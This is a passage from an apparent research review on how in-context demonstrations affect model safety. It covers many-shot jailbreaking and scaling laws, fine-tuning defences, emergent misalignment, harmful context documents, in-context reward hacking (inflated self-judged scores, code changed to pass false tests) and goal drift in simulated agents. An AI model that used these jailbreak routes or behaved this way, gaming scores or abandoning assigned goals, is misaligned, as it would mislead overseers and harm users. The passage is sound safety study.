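Changing the other terms has a larger effect. Halving K doubles the number of demonstrations needed at any prior. If training instead lowered P⁺ from 0.9 to 0.4, a prior of 0.01 would take about 16 demonstrations to overturn. The probability of rhyme would also never exceed 0.4, however many demonstrations the model saw, because p(n) approaches P⁺ as n grows. The prior sets the starting point, while P⁺, P⁻ and K together determine how quickly and how completely demonstrations bring a behaviour back, which this section calls learnability.

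### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models that they trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that emit symbols according to an unobserved state. Each process served as a task, and all five were equally common, so the researchers knew the true prior. The trained models used the GPT-2 architecture and had between 1 and 16 layers. Those with one or two layers did not learn in context. For the rest, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, and K rose with the length of each example, as expected if longer examples carry more information.

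The alternatives to the law were a power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve. All three can fit the data closely, but none of their parameters represents a prior or a model's knowledge of a task. The table gives the average errors, each measured as the root mean squared difference between predicted and actual probabilities, divided by the average actual probability.

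| Law | Toy models, whole curve | Toy models, predicted from first 5% | Toy models after supervised fine-tuning | Toy models after preference optimisation | Models from 1B to 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0704 | 0.0852 | 0.1628 |
| Power | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0695 | 0.0847 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0687 | 0.0839 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0684 | 0.0834 | 0.1599 |

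The Bayesian law fitted whole curves from the toy models slightly worse than every competitor. But given only the first 5% of a curve, it predicted the rest more accurately than the others at every model size, which would suit a tester limited to short prompts. Given the first 10%, the power law was already more accurate in the three largest models.

The larger test covered seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues filled each context window with demonstrations from six collections: two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of yes-or-no questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and a set of harmful requests based on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The logistic curve again had the lowest average error. The Bayesian law had the second lowest, but the difference between it and the two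 power laws was not statistically significant.

The regularity is clearest for simple questions about personality and much rougher for the harmful requests that safety training teaches models to refuse, a difference these averages don't show. The Bayesian law's error ranged from 0.008 to 0.109 on the personality questions, but from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B on the harmful requests. For Gemma 2B, the typical miss was larger than the average probability itself. The other laws did about as badly on these requests.

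A good fit would not show that models perform Bayesian inference, because non-Bayesian curves fit about as well. Arora and colleagues claim only that their results are compatible with a Bayesian reading. Other explanations of in-context learning are still possible. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, for example, treats the effect of many harmful demonstrations as an adaptation resembling fine-tuning.

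The law also assumes that the hundredth demonstration counts for as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the Bayesian framework but let the evidence accumulate more slowly:

> log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of demonstrations, and γ and α describe how fast evidence builds up. The term am is the effect of activation steering, a technique in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's internal activations, with strength m. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the behaviour takes over:

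> N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 demonstrations of five personas: the three traits that Arora and colleagues used, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour at held-out steering strengths was 0.98, and the correlation for N* was 0.97. Steering shifted the learning curve left or right, as a change in the prior would.

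If evidence accumulates this way, lowering the prior protects a model better than the rhyme example suggests. For illustration, if α = 0.5 and γ is set so that 4.2 demonstrations still overcome a prior of 0.01, then overcoming a prior of 0.0001 takes about 16.8 demonstrations instead of 8.4. The odds still rise without limit as demonstrations are added, so the behaviour eventually returns.

The curve is S-shaped. Behaviour barely changes over the first demonstrations, shifts quickly around N*, and then levels off. A model that looks stable when tested with ten demonstrations may therefore be close to the shift. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that developers could predict N*. However, their formula describes averages over many prompts, and they tested it on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with behaviours that are either present or absent.

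### Whether alignment lowers only the prior

Arora and colleagues conclude that alignment makes harmful behaviour less likely before the model sees any examples, but does not reduce the model's ability to learn that behaviour from examples in the prompt. If they are right, more training of the same kind would only increase the number of examples needed to bring the behaviour back, and developers would need a different kind of training to prevent it.

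The main evidence comes from comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In the fitted law, the instruction-tuned model starts with lower priors for the harmful requests and the three personality traits, but its posteriors still rise towards certainty. On the personality questions, instruction tuning raised the learned probability P⁺ from between 0.53 and 0.63 to above 0.98, so given enough demonstrations, the instruction-tuned model took on a persona more consistently than the base model.

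On the harmful requests, however, P⁺ fell from 0.845 in the base model to 0.391 in the instruction-tuned one. Under the law, P⁺ limits how fully demonstrations can bring the behaviour back, so training appears to have more than halved that limit here. The efficiency term also changed, falling by more than half on each of the three personality traits and rising from 0.015 to 0.035 on the harmful requests. In these fits, then, the prior was not the only thing that changed.

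The drop in P⁺ warrants some caution because Arora and colleagues measured compliance by the probability of one fixed opening phrase, so a model that complied using different words would appear to resist. The law also fits this collection less closely than the others. The comparison therefore supports the claim well for personality traits but leaves it unsettled for harmful requests.

The toy models allow a cleaner test because the researchers controlled how much post-training each one received. They fine-tuned the models on text from one of the five processes, using 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes through the original training data. Once fine-tuning passed a threshold, the prior shifted abruptly towards that process. With enough fine-tuning, the learned probabilities for the other four processes also fell, so the models had lost some of their knowledge of those processes.

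Arora and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO went further, lowering the learned probabilities for all five processes, including the favoured one, and distorting the learning curves so much that every law fitted them less well. This is a kind of suppression, but a developer is unlikely to want it because it damaged the behaviour that the training was supposed to encourage.

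The toy results suggest that whether learnability changes depends on how much training a model receives. Arora and colleagues similarly suggest that their Llama result may arise because instruction tuning uses too little computation, compared with pre-training, to change what the model knows about a task. If so, heavier post-training might change that knowledge.

An experiment from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model towards one side of six cultural contrasts, such as individualism against collectivism. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions on which reasonable people differ. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question when the prompt mentioned no perspective. At first they could still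 answer from the opposite side when told to, but they gradually lost that ability as training continued.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models refused to take the other side or could no longer identify it. They showed a model a description of one perspective and asked which of two answers matched it. The model failed this test on most of the questions where an instruction to switch sides had failed, and refusal explained only a small share of the failures. In the scaling law's terms, the default shifted first, much as a prior would, and the knowledge of what the other side would say deteriorated later.

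This is good evidence that post-training can change more than the prior. The evidence bears only indirectly on harmful demonstrations, because Dierking and colleagues steered the models with instructions, and models handle instructions and demonstrations through partly different mechanisms. Fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the new default mostly in place. That is welcome in an assistant that serves people with different values, but it also means that a dangerous behaviour may be recoverable after training meant to erase it.

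### What counts as evidence for the model

The scaling law describes prompts in which every demonstration points the same way, but real contexts are mixed. A long conversation might contain fifty ordinary requests with helpful answers and a few harmful ones. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, asked what a model infers from such a mixture. They set out three hypotheses:

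- Total count: the model learns that the assistant complies with requests, so a harmless demonstration weakens refusals as much as a harmful one.
- Harmful count: only the harmful demonstrations matter, because the model already answers harmless requests and learns nothing from seeing it done.
- Joint count: both kinds matter, but unequally. Harmless demonstrations may amplify the effect of the harmful ones or dilute it.

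They tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B) on 1,404 harmful requests from three safety benchmarks, with two random selections of demonstrations for each. A separate model judged whether each reply was a refusal. With no demonstrations, the models complied with between 10.3% (GPT-OSS) and 33.8% (Llama) of the requests.

The total-count hypothesis failed first. When Dai and Patel held the number of demonstrations fixed and raised the harmful share, compliance generally rose in Llama, OLMo and Gemma. It barely moved in GPT-OSS, where the statistical test rejected the hypothesis for some sets of demonstrations and not for others. To choose between the remaining hypotheses, they kept the number of harmful demonstrations fixed, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

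> logit P(comply) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations. A β₂ near zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution. The last column below converts each coefficient into the change in the odds of compliance from adding 31 harmless demonstrations to a context that had none.

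| Model | β₂ | Result | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.2010 | Dilution | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1782 | Dilution | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.0118 | No significant effect | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.0319 | Slight amplification | 1.12 |

In Gemma and Llama, ordinary helpful exchanges roughly halved the odds that the model would comply with a harmful request. Even when a quarter of its 64 demonstrations were harmful, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with an empty context. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless exchanges reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. The topic of the exchanges seems to matter little, because the same patterns appeared with general conversation, requests that only sound dangerous, and harmless rewrites of harmful requests.

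Bayes' theorem can accommodate all of these outcomes. Suppose the model is choosing between "comply with everything" and "comply unless the request is harmful". A helpful answer to a harmless question is equally likely under both, so it should leave the odds unchanged, as in OLMo. But the same answer becomes evidence for refusing harmful requests if the model associates ordinary helpfulness with a safe assistant, or for complying with them if it associates helpfulness with compliance in general. The theorem does not predict which association a model will have, so researchers have to measure it.

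Another result from Dai and Patel conflicts directly with the simple law, which implies that the order of the demonstrations is irrelevant because a product of probabilities is the same in any order. When they rearranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, compliance varied by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, and later demonstrations had more influence. This recency effect cannot explain the dilution, because the harmful demonstrations always came last in the dilution experiments. But it does mean that the number of harmful examples is an incomplete measure of the risk from a context.

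Dai and Patel also tested whether a model could learn from demonstrations without imitating their conduct. They began every demonstrated answer with the same neutral word and checked whether the model copied it. Llama used the word in 86.9% of its refusals, so it was picking up a pattern from the demonstrations even when it declined to imitate their conduct. Gemma almost never copied the word when it refused, although it sometimes did when it complied. Gemma's refusals appear to replace the whole reply. A tester who records only whether a model refused would miss this difference between the models.

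### Model size and the stages of training

Larger models might need more examples before suppressed behaviour returns, because their refusals are usually more capable, or fewer, because they learn better from context. Arora and colleagues found some evidence in their toy models that behaviour is harder to suppress in larger models. Shifting the prior took more fine-tuning as model size increased, while the learned probabilities changed after about the same amount at every size. An earlier design, which gave every model the same number of training steps, showed greater differences between sizes, mainly because the small models were undertrained.

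The toy models that learned in context had only 22 million to 114 million parameters, so the trend may not extend to models thousands of times larger. Among the four models that Dai and Patel tested, differences in training seem to matter more than size. With 64 demonstrations, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma's compliance was 34 to 42 percentage points higher than with none, depending on what share of the demonstrations were harmful. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS barely changed. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the change ranged from a fall of 10.5 points when a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful to a rise of 17 points when three quarters were.

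The evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning helps models learn from examples. In the Llama comparison by Arora and colleagues, the instruction-tuned model learned better from demonstrations than the base model on everything except the harmful requests. But *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction tuning makes models harder to steer with examples across a broad set of tasks. It suggests several possible causes, including priors too strong for demonstrations to override easily and too much training on questions with a single correct answer. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement, because the reasoning benchmarks that Arora and colleagues used have single correct answers.

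Dai and Patel used OLMo to see which stage of post-training shapes the response to mixed contexts, because its developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.0919, so 31 harmless demonstrations raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. At that point, general cooperativeness carried over to harmful requests. After preference optimisation with DPO, β₂ was −0.0114 and no longer differed significantly from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning, on tasks with checkable answers, lowered compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged at −0.0118.

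Dai and Patel credit preference optimisation with breaking the link between cooperativeness and harmful compliance, and the timing supports them. Elsewhere in the same work they write only that preference optimisation "coincides with" the shift. This caution is sensible, because the stages differ in their data as well as their method, and the result comes from a single series of models. If the preference data contained many refusals of harmful requests, supervised fine-tuning on similar data might have had the same effect. The OLMo result is also not a general rule about preference optimisation, since the finished Gemma and Llama models show dilution instead of no effect.

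### Training that flattens the curve

If post-training can alter learnability, a developer could try to alter it deliberately. But in their 2024 work on many harmful demonstrations, Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the starting point of the curve and left its slope unchanged, so an attacker only needed a longer prompt. This is what we would expect if training only lowers the prior.

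Ackerman and Panickssery obtained a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples. Some were contexts full of harmful or insulting demonstrations that ended with an appropriate reply, and the rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles to preserve in-context learning. They then measured how the probability of an inappropriate reply changed as they added demonstrations from four collections, two of which were not used in training.

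On three of the four collections, extra demonstrations no longer made an inappropriate reply more likely. On the remaining one, a set of harmful questions from the same source as the training data, the slope persisted. The replies themselves improved on all four. Two language models acted as judges and assessed the answers to the longest prompts, which held 48 demonstrations in most cases and 28 in one:

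| Demonstrations | Appropriate replies before | Appropriate replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, first new source | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, second new source | 78–79% | 96% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |

The model kept most of its useful learning. It was as good as before at labelling the digits in strings of ones and zeros as odd or even, a task it could only learn from the demonstrations. Over-refusal fell significantly, and its score on a general test of conversation was 7.73 out of 10, not significantly different from 7.85 before. The main drawback was the style of its replies. In long, ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the new model's 18% to 22% of the time, although they found nothing inappropriate in the new ones. Ackerman and Panickssery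 expect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

They attribute their success to the variety of the training contexts. Chat models use special markers to tell the user's words from the assistant's, and a company can filter those markers out of anything a user submits. The training set included some contexts with genuine markers and some with imitations. Without the imitations, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Filtering alone also worked well against the harmful questions but left the model open to insults, where only 27–46% of its replies were appropriate.

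The scaling law suggests why this training might reduce harmful learning without reducing learning in general. Ordinary safety training makes the task "comply with harmful requests" less probable, but a long run of such compliance is still strong evidence for that task. Training on contexts where a good reply follows a run of bad ones gives the model another task that fits the harmful demonstrations. They are just as probable under that task, so they stop being evidence that the next reply should be harmful. Digits and labels are unaffected because the training included no similar reversal for them. Neither Arora nor Ackerman and their colleagues tested this conjecture.

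Interventions inside the model were less selective. Ackerman and Panickssery tried adding vectors to the model's activations to help it distinguish its own words from a user's imitation of them. Weak vectors did nothing against the harmful demonstrations, and strong ones also disrupted ordinary in-context learning.

The biggest reservation about the fine-tuning result is that the tests were short. The model's context window held 8,192 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept. On the collection where the slope persisted, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens. Training on longer contexts might move that point, but they did not test this. They also note that anyone with access to a model's weights can undo any kind of safety fine-tuning.

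GPT-OSS-20B may be a released model with similar training. Its compliance stayed low with as many as 128 demonstrations, and Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it to resist long harmful contexts. Their experiment does not establish how much useful in-context learning the model kept. It answered harmful requests with a standard refusal that ignored the format of the demonstrations, and a model that could no longer learn from its context would have passed the same test. Ackerman and Panickssery could rule out such a loss in Llama only because they also gave it something harmless to learn.

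## What models learn from context that nobody meant to teach

A context can make a model behave worse even when nobody is attacking it. If an inexperienced programmer asks Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, for help with a file that has security flaws, the code it adds is more likely to contain flaws too.

Researchers have reported similar effects in models that read long documents, revise their own essays or manage a simulated investment fund. In-context learning could explain all of these effects, but a model may also give a worse answer after a long prompt because it looked up a harmful fact, obeyed the latest message or continued an unfinished task.

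### Wrong answers in the demonstrations

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied a simple form of unintended imitation. They gave 11 models text-classification tasks from 14 datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations in the prompt whose labels were consistently wrong. In an additional toy task, a prompt might label every vegetable as a sport.

After 40 wrong demonstrations, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the demonstrations had taught. Prompts in which only half the labels were wrong still lowered its accuracy by 12 points.

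To find where the error arises, Halawi and colleagues used the "logit lens", which converts the model's internal state after any layer into a prediction. Through the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations were right or wrong. It then diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which it improved with correct demonstrations and declined with wrong ones. They call the decline "overthinking", because the model would have done better if it had stopped earlier. The critical layer was nearly the same for every dataset in a given model. In GPT-J, it was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

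They then removed different components of GPT-J after layer 16:

| Components removed | Accuracy with wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Almost all of the recoverable loss therefore came from the late attention heads. But the effect was much smaller in other models. Removing the late layers gained less than 3 points in GPT2-XL and less than 1 in GPT-NeoX.

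Some of the late heads copy wrong labels. When the toy task asks about "beet", these heads attend to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and make "sport" a more likely answer. Halawi and colleagues call them "false induction heads". They identified five in GPT-J using only the toy task, then disabled them on the 14 real datasets. This closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, with little loss when the labels were correct. Disabling five random heads barely helped. When only half the labels were wrong, which is probably closer to ordinary use, disabling the false induction heads closed about 15% of the gap.

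In-context learning clearly caused the error. The researchers changed only the labels, the model reproduced that specific error, and disabling components that copy labels reduced it. The model was also sensitive to whether the original labels were true, so it had not merely learned a new vocabulary in which "sport" means vegetable. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels "positive" and "negative" in one dataset with "A" and "B", which have no prior meaning. The middle layers had predicted the right label better than chance with the meaningful labels, but did not with "A" and "B".

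These findings are now mainly of historical interest. The models had at most 20 billion parameters, the tasks were all classification, and the five heads accounted for less than half of the gap. Yin and Steinhardt later found that induction and function-vector scores are correlated, so some of those heads may have done more than copy labels. Belrose and colleagues developed a more refined way to read the middle layers and used it to detect prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found that when the demonstrated answers to addition problems are all one too high, models solve the ordinary problem first and then add one. It also identified two further groups of heads that help process false demonstrations.

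### From narrow examples to broad misbehaviour

Wrong labels teach a model to make one kind of mistake, but in emergent misalignment a model learns from narrow bad examples and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident when they fine-tuned models on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 6,000 examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The model had evidently learned both from the code and from what the examples implied about their author's intentions.

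Afonin and colleagues have since argued that narrow examples in a prompt can produce broad misalignment, as narrow fine-tuning can. If so, the misalignment may have the same cause in both cases.

The role that the model adopts is the best candidate for a shared cause. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model learns to continue a text as its author would, and that post-training then teaches it to play one character, the helpful assistant, by default. Bad examples in either the training data or the prompt may suggest that a different character is speaking. This extends the Bayesian account, in which demonstrations are evidence about the task, to roles. It would also explain how a long conversation could draw a chatbot out of character. During a two-hour exchange, Microsoft's Bing told the columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack computers, which is consistent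 with this explanation but does not test it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of internal directions that exist before fine-tuning and are shared across four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Suppressing these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Because this changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights, a prompt might also activate the directions. However, the experiment used injected vectors and does not show that demonstrations have the same effect.

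*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers weaker support from fine-tuning. It trained models on bad behaviour under a prompt that assigned them a persona, such as a "Competitor", and measured how much the behaviour spread beyond that prompt. In runs where it had first trained the model to respond under the persona as it would by default, the behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. The role that a context evokes therefore affects what a model learns in its weights, but this doesn't show that context alone can teach the behaviour.

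Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment spreads outwards from the training data in a predictable way, rather than being a switch to a generally evil persona. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured how far its internal representation of each test question lay from the average of the training data. The closer a question was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

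They then compared fine-tuning with two ways of producing harmful answers through the prompt. The averages below cover four models, and a separate model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

| Source of the misbehaviour | Correlation between distance and harmfulness | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| A system prompt that tells the model to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
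| Eight harmful demonstrations | +0.43 | 17.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and prompting work in fundamentally different ways. But their eight demonstrations were harmful answers to general questions, not the narrow examples that define emergent misalignment, such as bad code or bad medical advice. The experiment shows that a few harmful demonstrations can lead to harmful answers, but it did not test whether narrow ones in a prompt would do the same.

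The distance measure also weakens the comparison. Li and colleagues appear to have measured distance from the insecure code in all three conditions, although the prompted models never saw that code. If a prompted model also generalises from its examples, its answers should depend on distance from the eight demonstrations. General questions may well lie far from code in the model's representations, and if so, the fine-tuning theory would itself predict a positive correlation. The correlation also varied widely between models, which the average obscures. It was above +0.7 in two models, +0.23 in another and about zero in the fourth.

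Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence against a shared cause. They fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, then extracted the internal direction most associated with misaligned answers in each. The two directions were almost unrelated. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the code model's direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with a single "evil" direction. They may still be compatible with a shared set of directions in the original model, because Li and colleagues extracted the two directions after fine-tuning, which could have combined the same components differently.

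A shared cause for the effects of fine-tuning and in-context demonstrations is therefore plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. A direct test would use the same narrow examples for fine-tuning and as demonstrations. It would measure distance from those examples in both cases and check whether suppressing the same internal directions prevents both effects.

### Documents that make a request more dangerous

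In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a document can make a model less safe without showing it any bad answers to imitate. They collected web texts on topics such as fraud and self-harm and paired them with requests that crowd workers wrote to elicit unsafe replies. The benchmark has 1,543 pairs, with an average of 5,424 words of context.

All 16 models tested, most of them released in 2024, were less safe when the request came with a document than when it came alone. The share of safe results fell from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The scoring exaggerates the decline somewhat, because models had to give two safe answers with a document, one with the request before the text and one with it after. Without a document, they had to give only one.

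A smaller experiment separates the effect of a document's content from its length. Lu and colleagues took 400 of the requests and ran each in four settings:

- with no context
- with words chosen at random from a large vocabulary
- with a document about a different safety issue
- with the original, relevant document

For each request, the three contexts (the relevant document, irrelevant documents and random words) were the same length. The two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models were all least safe with the relevant document, and the other two contexts had similar effects to each other. In the Llama models, though, the differences between the three contexts were fairly small.

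Context length seems to matter more for the Llama models than for the GPT-4o models. In a further test on 200 long documents, Lu and colleagues first gave each model the most relevant passages and then added less relevant ones. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that.

This is at most a weak case of learning from examples, because the documents contain no requests paired with replies. A relevant document may simply supply the facts the model needs to comply, which is closer to looking something up. It may also make a harmful request resemble ordinary office work, such as summarising a report. Both could count as in-context learning under the broad definition, but neither requires the model to learn a new way of behaving. An experiment could separate these two explanations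 by comparing two documents on the same crime, one that explains how the criminals did it and one that describes only the trial. If both made the model equally unsafe, useful facts could not be the explanation.

The experiment also only partly covers harm without an attacker. The documents were ordinary web pages, but the crowd workers were trying to get unsafe answers.

### Feedback and self-revision

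A model that revises its own work over several rounds may begin reward hacking, which means improving its score without doing the job better. The term usually describes a failure during training, when developers reward a model for the wrong thing, but in-context reward hacking happens within a single conversation.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both judge and author. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote the essay. The researchers repeated this for five rounds on 23 human-written essays. Human graders then scored every version by the same criteria, without seeing the conversation.

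When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores eventually fell. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and the human graders thought its later essays were improving.

A fresh copy of the GPT-3.5 judge that hadn't seen the conversation history gave scores close to the human ones, so the history was a cause of the inflation. Pan and colleagues' explanation is that author and judge miss the same flaws and gradually converge on essays that both overrate, but the fresh copy should then have overrated those essays too. The history may instead have raised the judge's scores directly, perhaps because the judge treated revision as a sign of improvement.

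That explanation is also incomplete. The gap between judge and humans was clear only when the author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds. It became statistically insignificant when one could see more than the other, even though the judge still saw some earlier rounds. The experiment therefore shows that context caused the inflated scores, but not what the model learned from it.

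Pan and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by another group, in which repeatedly rewriting tweets to make them more engaging also made them more toxic. The toxicity was a harmful side effect of pursuing the score, whereas the essays failed by the standard the judge was supposed to apply.

False feedback from outside can have a similar effect. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail them. Over several rounds of feedback, all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended up with worse programs than they had started with. Most models seldom cheated by writing the expected answer directly into the program. More often, they changed the program to solve a different problem, apparently because they concluded that they had misread the original.

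The false feedback caused these errors, but learning is only one possible explanation for them. A programming assistant is supposed to change a program that fails a test, so a model could make the same mistake by obeying the latest message. GPT-5's behaviour fits this explanation fairly well, because it often reversed a bad change when the next feedback was correct. Claude more often compounded its errors, which looks more like it had acquired a false belief from the context.

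Training can make models more or less vulnerable. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at programming with feedback, and the number of errors they classified as reward hacking rose from 229 to 855. When they included false tests in the training, the number fell to 85. The model trained with false tests did slightly worse on a separate set of programming problems, and they suggest that it had become more reluctant to accept feedback in general.

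### Goal drift in agents

More seriously, an agent's own record may change which goal it pursues. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. In their main experiment on its causes, they used the system prompt to instruct an agent to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. To switch goals, the agent had to notice that the first phase was over, buy low-emission shares and sell the others.

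The agents were worse at switching back the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all of its old shares. Agents generally failed to sell old shares more often than they bought the wrong ones.

Arike and colleagues tested three possible causes of the drift. The first was that the instructions were too far back in the context, so they replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length. Drift fell substantially on nearly every measure, which suggests that length alone was not the main cause.

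The second was that the agents were imitating the behaviour in their logs. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings and kept the messages the agents had responded to. The more random replies the log contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. Models that had drifted more in the original experiment also tended to do worse here, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the result "only suggestive", although elsewhere they name pattern-matching as the primary mechanism. The test also shows only that an agent may continue a log full of nonsense, which is quite different from adopting a new goal.

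The third was that weaker agents fail to remind themselves of the real goal. GPT-4o mini did better when it continued a log that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and Claude did worse with GPT-4o mini's log. But most of these differences were also not statistically significant, and a large gap between the models remained.

Exchanging logs is nevertheless a good way to look for in-context learning, since the model and its instructions stay the same. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to newer models in the same simulated fund. These models showed almost no drift when they managed the fund themselves for 30 steps, even with news and messages urging them to abandon the goal of profit. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in its direction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally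 moved even further from the assigned goal. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the experiments.

The result for Qwen and Gemini is good evidence that an agent can learn from a record to continue a mistake. Other models inherited the earlier agent's shares as well as its log, and either could have contributed to their drift. The drift score depends on what the fund currently holds, so a model that understood the goal would still score badly until it sold those shares. In one version of the experiment, most models correctly identified the goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the old holdings, which could be an unfinished job more than a learned goal. Clearer instructions to use the whole budget, including existing shares, eliminated most of GPT-5-mini's drift. Starting a model with the same portfolio and an empty log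 would help separate the effect of the shares from that of the log.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let each agent build its own record. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed its system prompt to require low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the reasoning version of Claude usually succeeded. The record again seems to have influenced behaviour, but a model could fail to switch without learning a goal from the record. For instance, it could miss the change to the system prompt.

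Giving too little weight to the system prompt does not fully explain why models drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the system prompt when a user directly contradicted it, yet it was one of the most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models showed the reverse pattern in some tests.

The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which agents had to rank patients by priority, and most of the models recovered quickly after inheriting a bad record. The researchers think the simpler task is the most likely reason, but differences in simulation length or in the models' own values may also have contributed.

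The emergency room example also shows that drift and harm are different. The agent was assigned to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, so it "drifted" if it put the sickest patients first. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent with a bad goal could be more dangerous if it never drifted, because it would pursue that goal more steadily and might be harder to correct.

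## Using examples of safe replies as a safeguard

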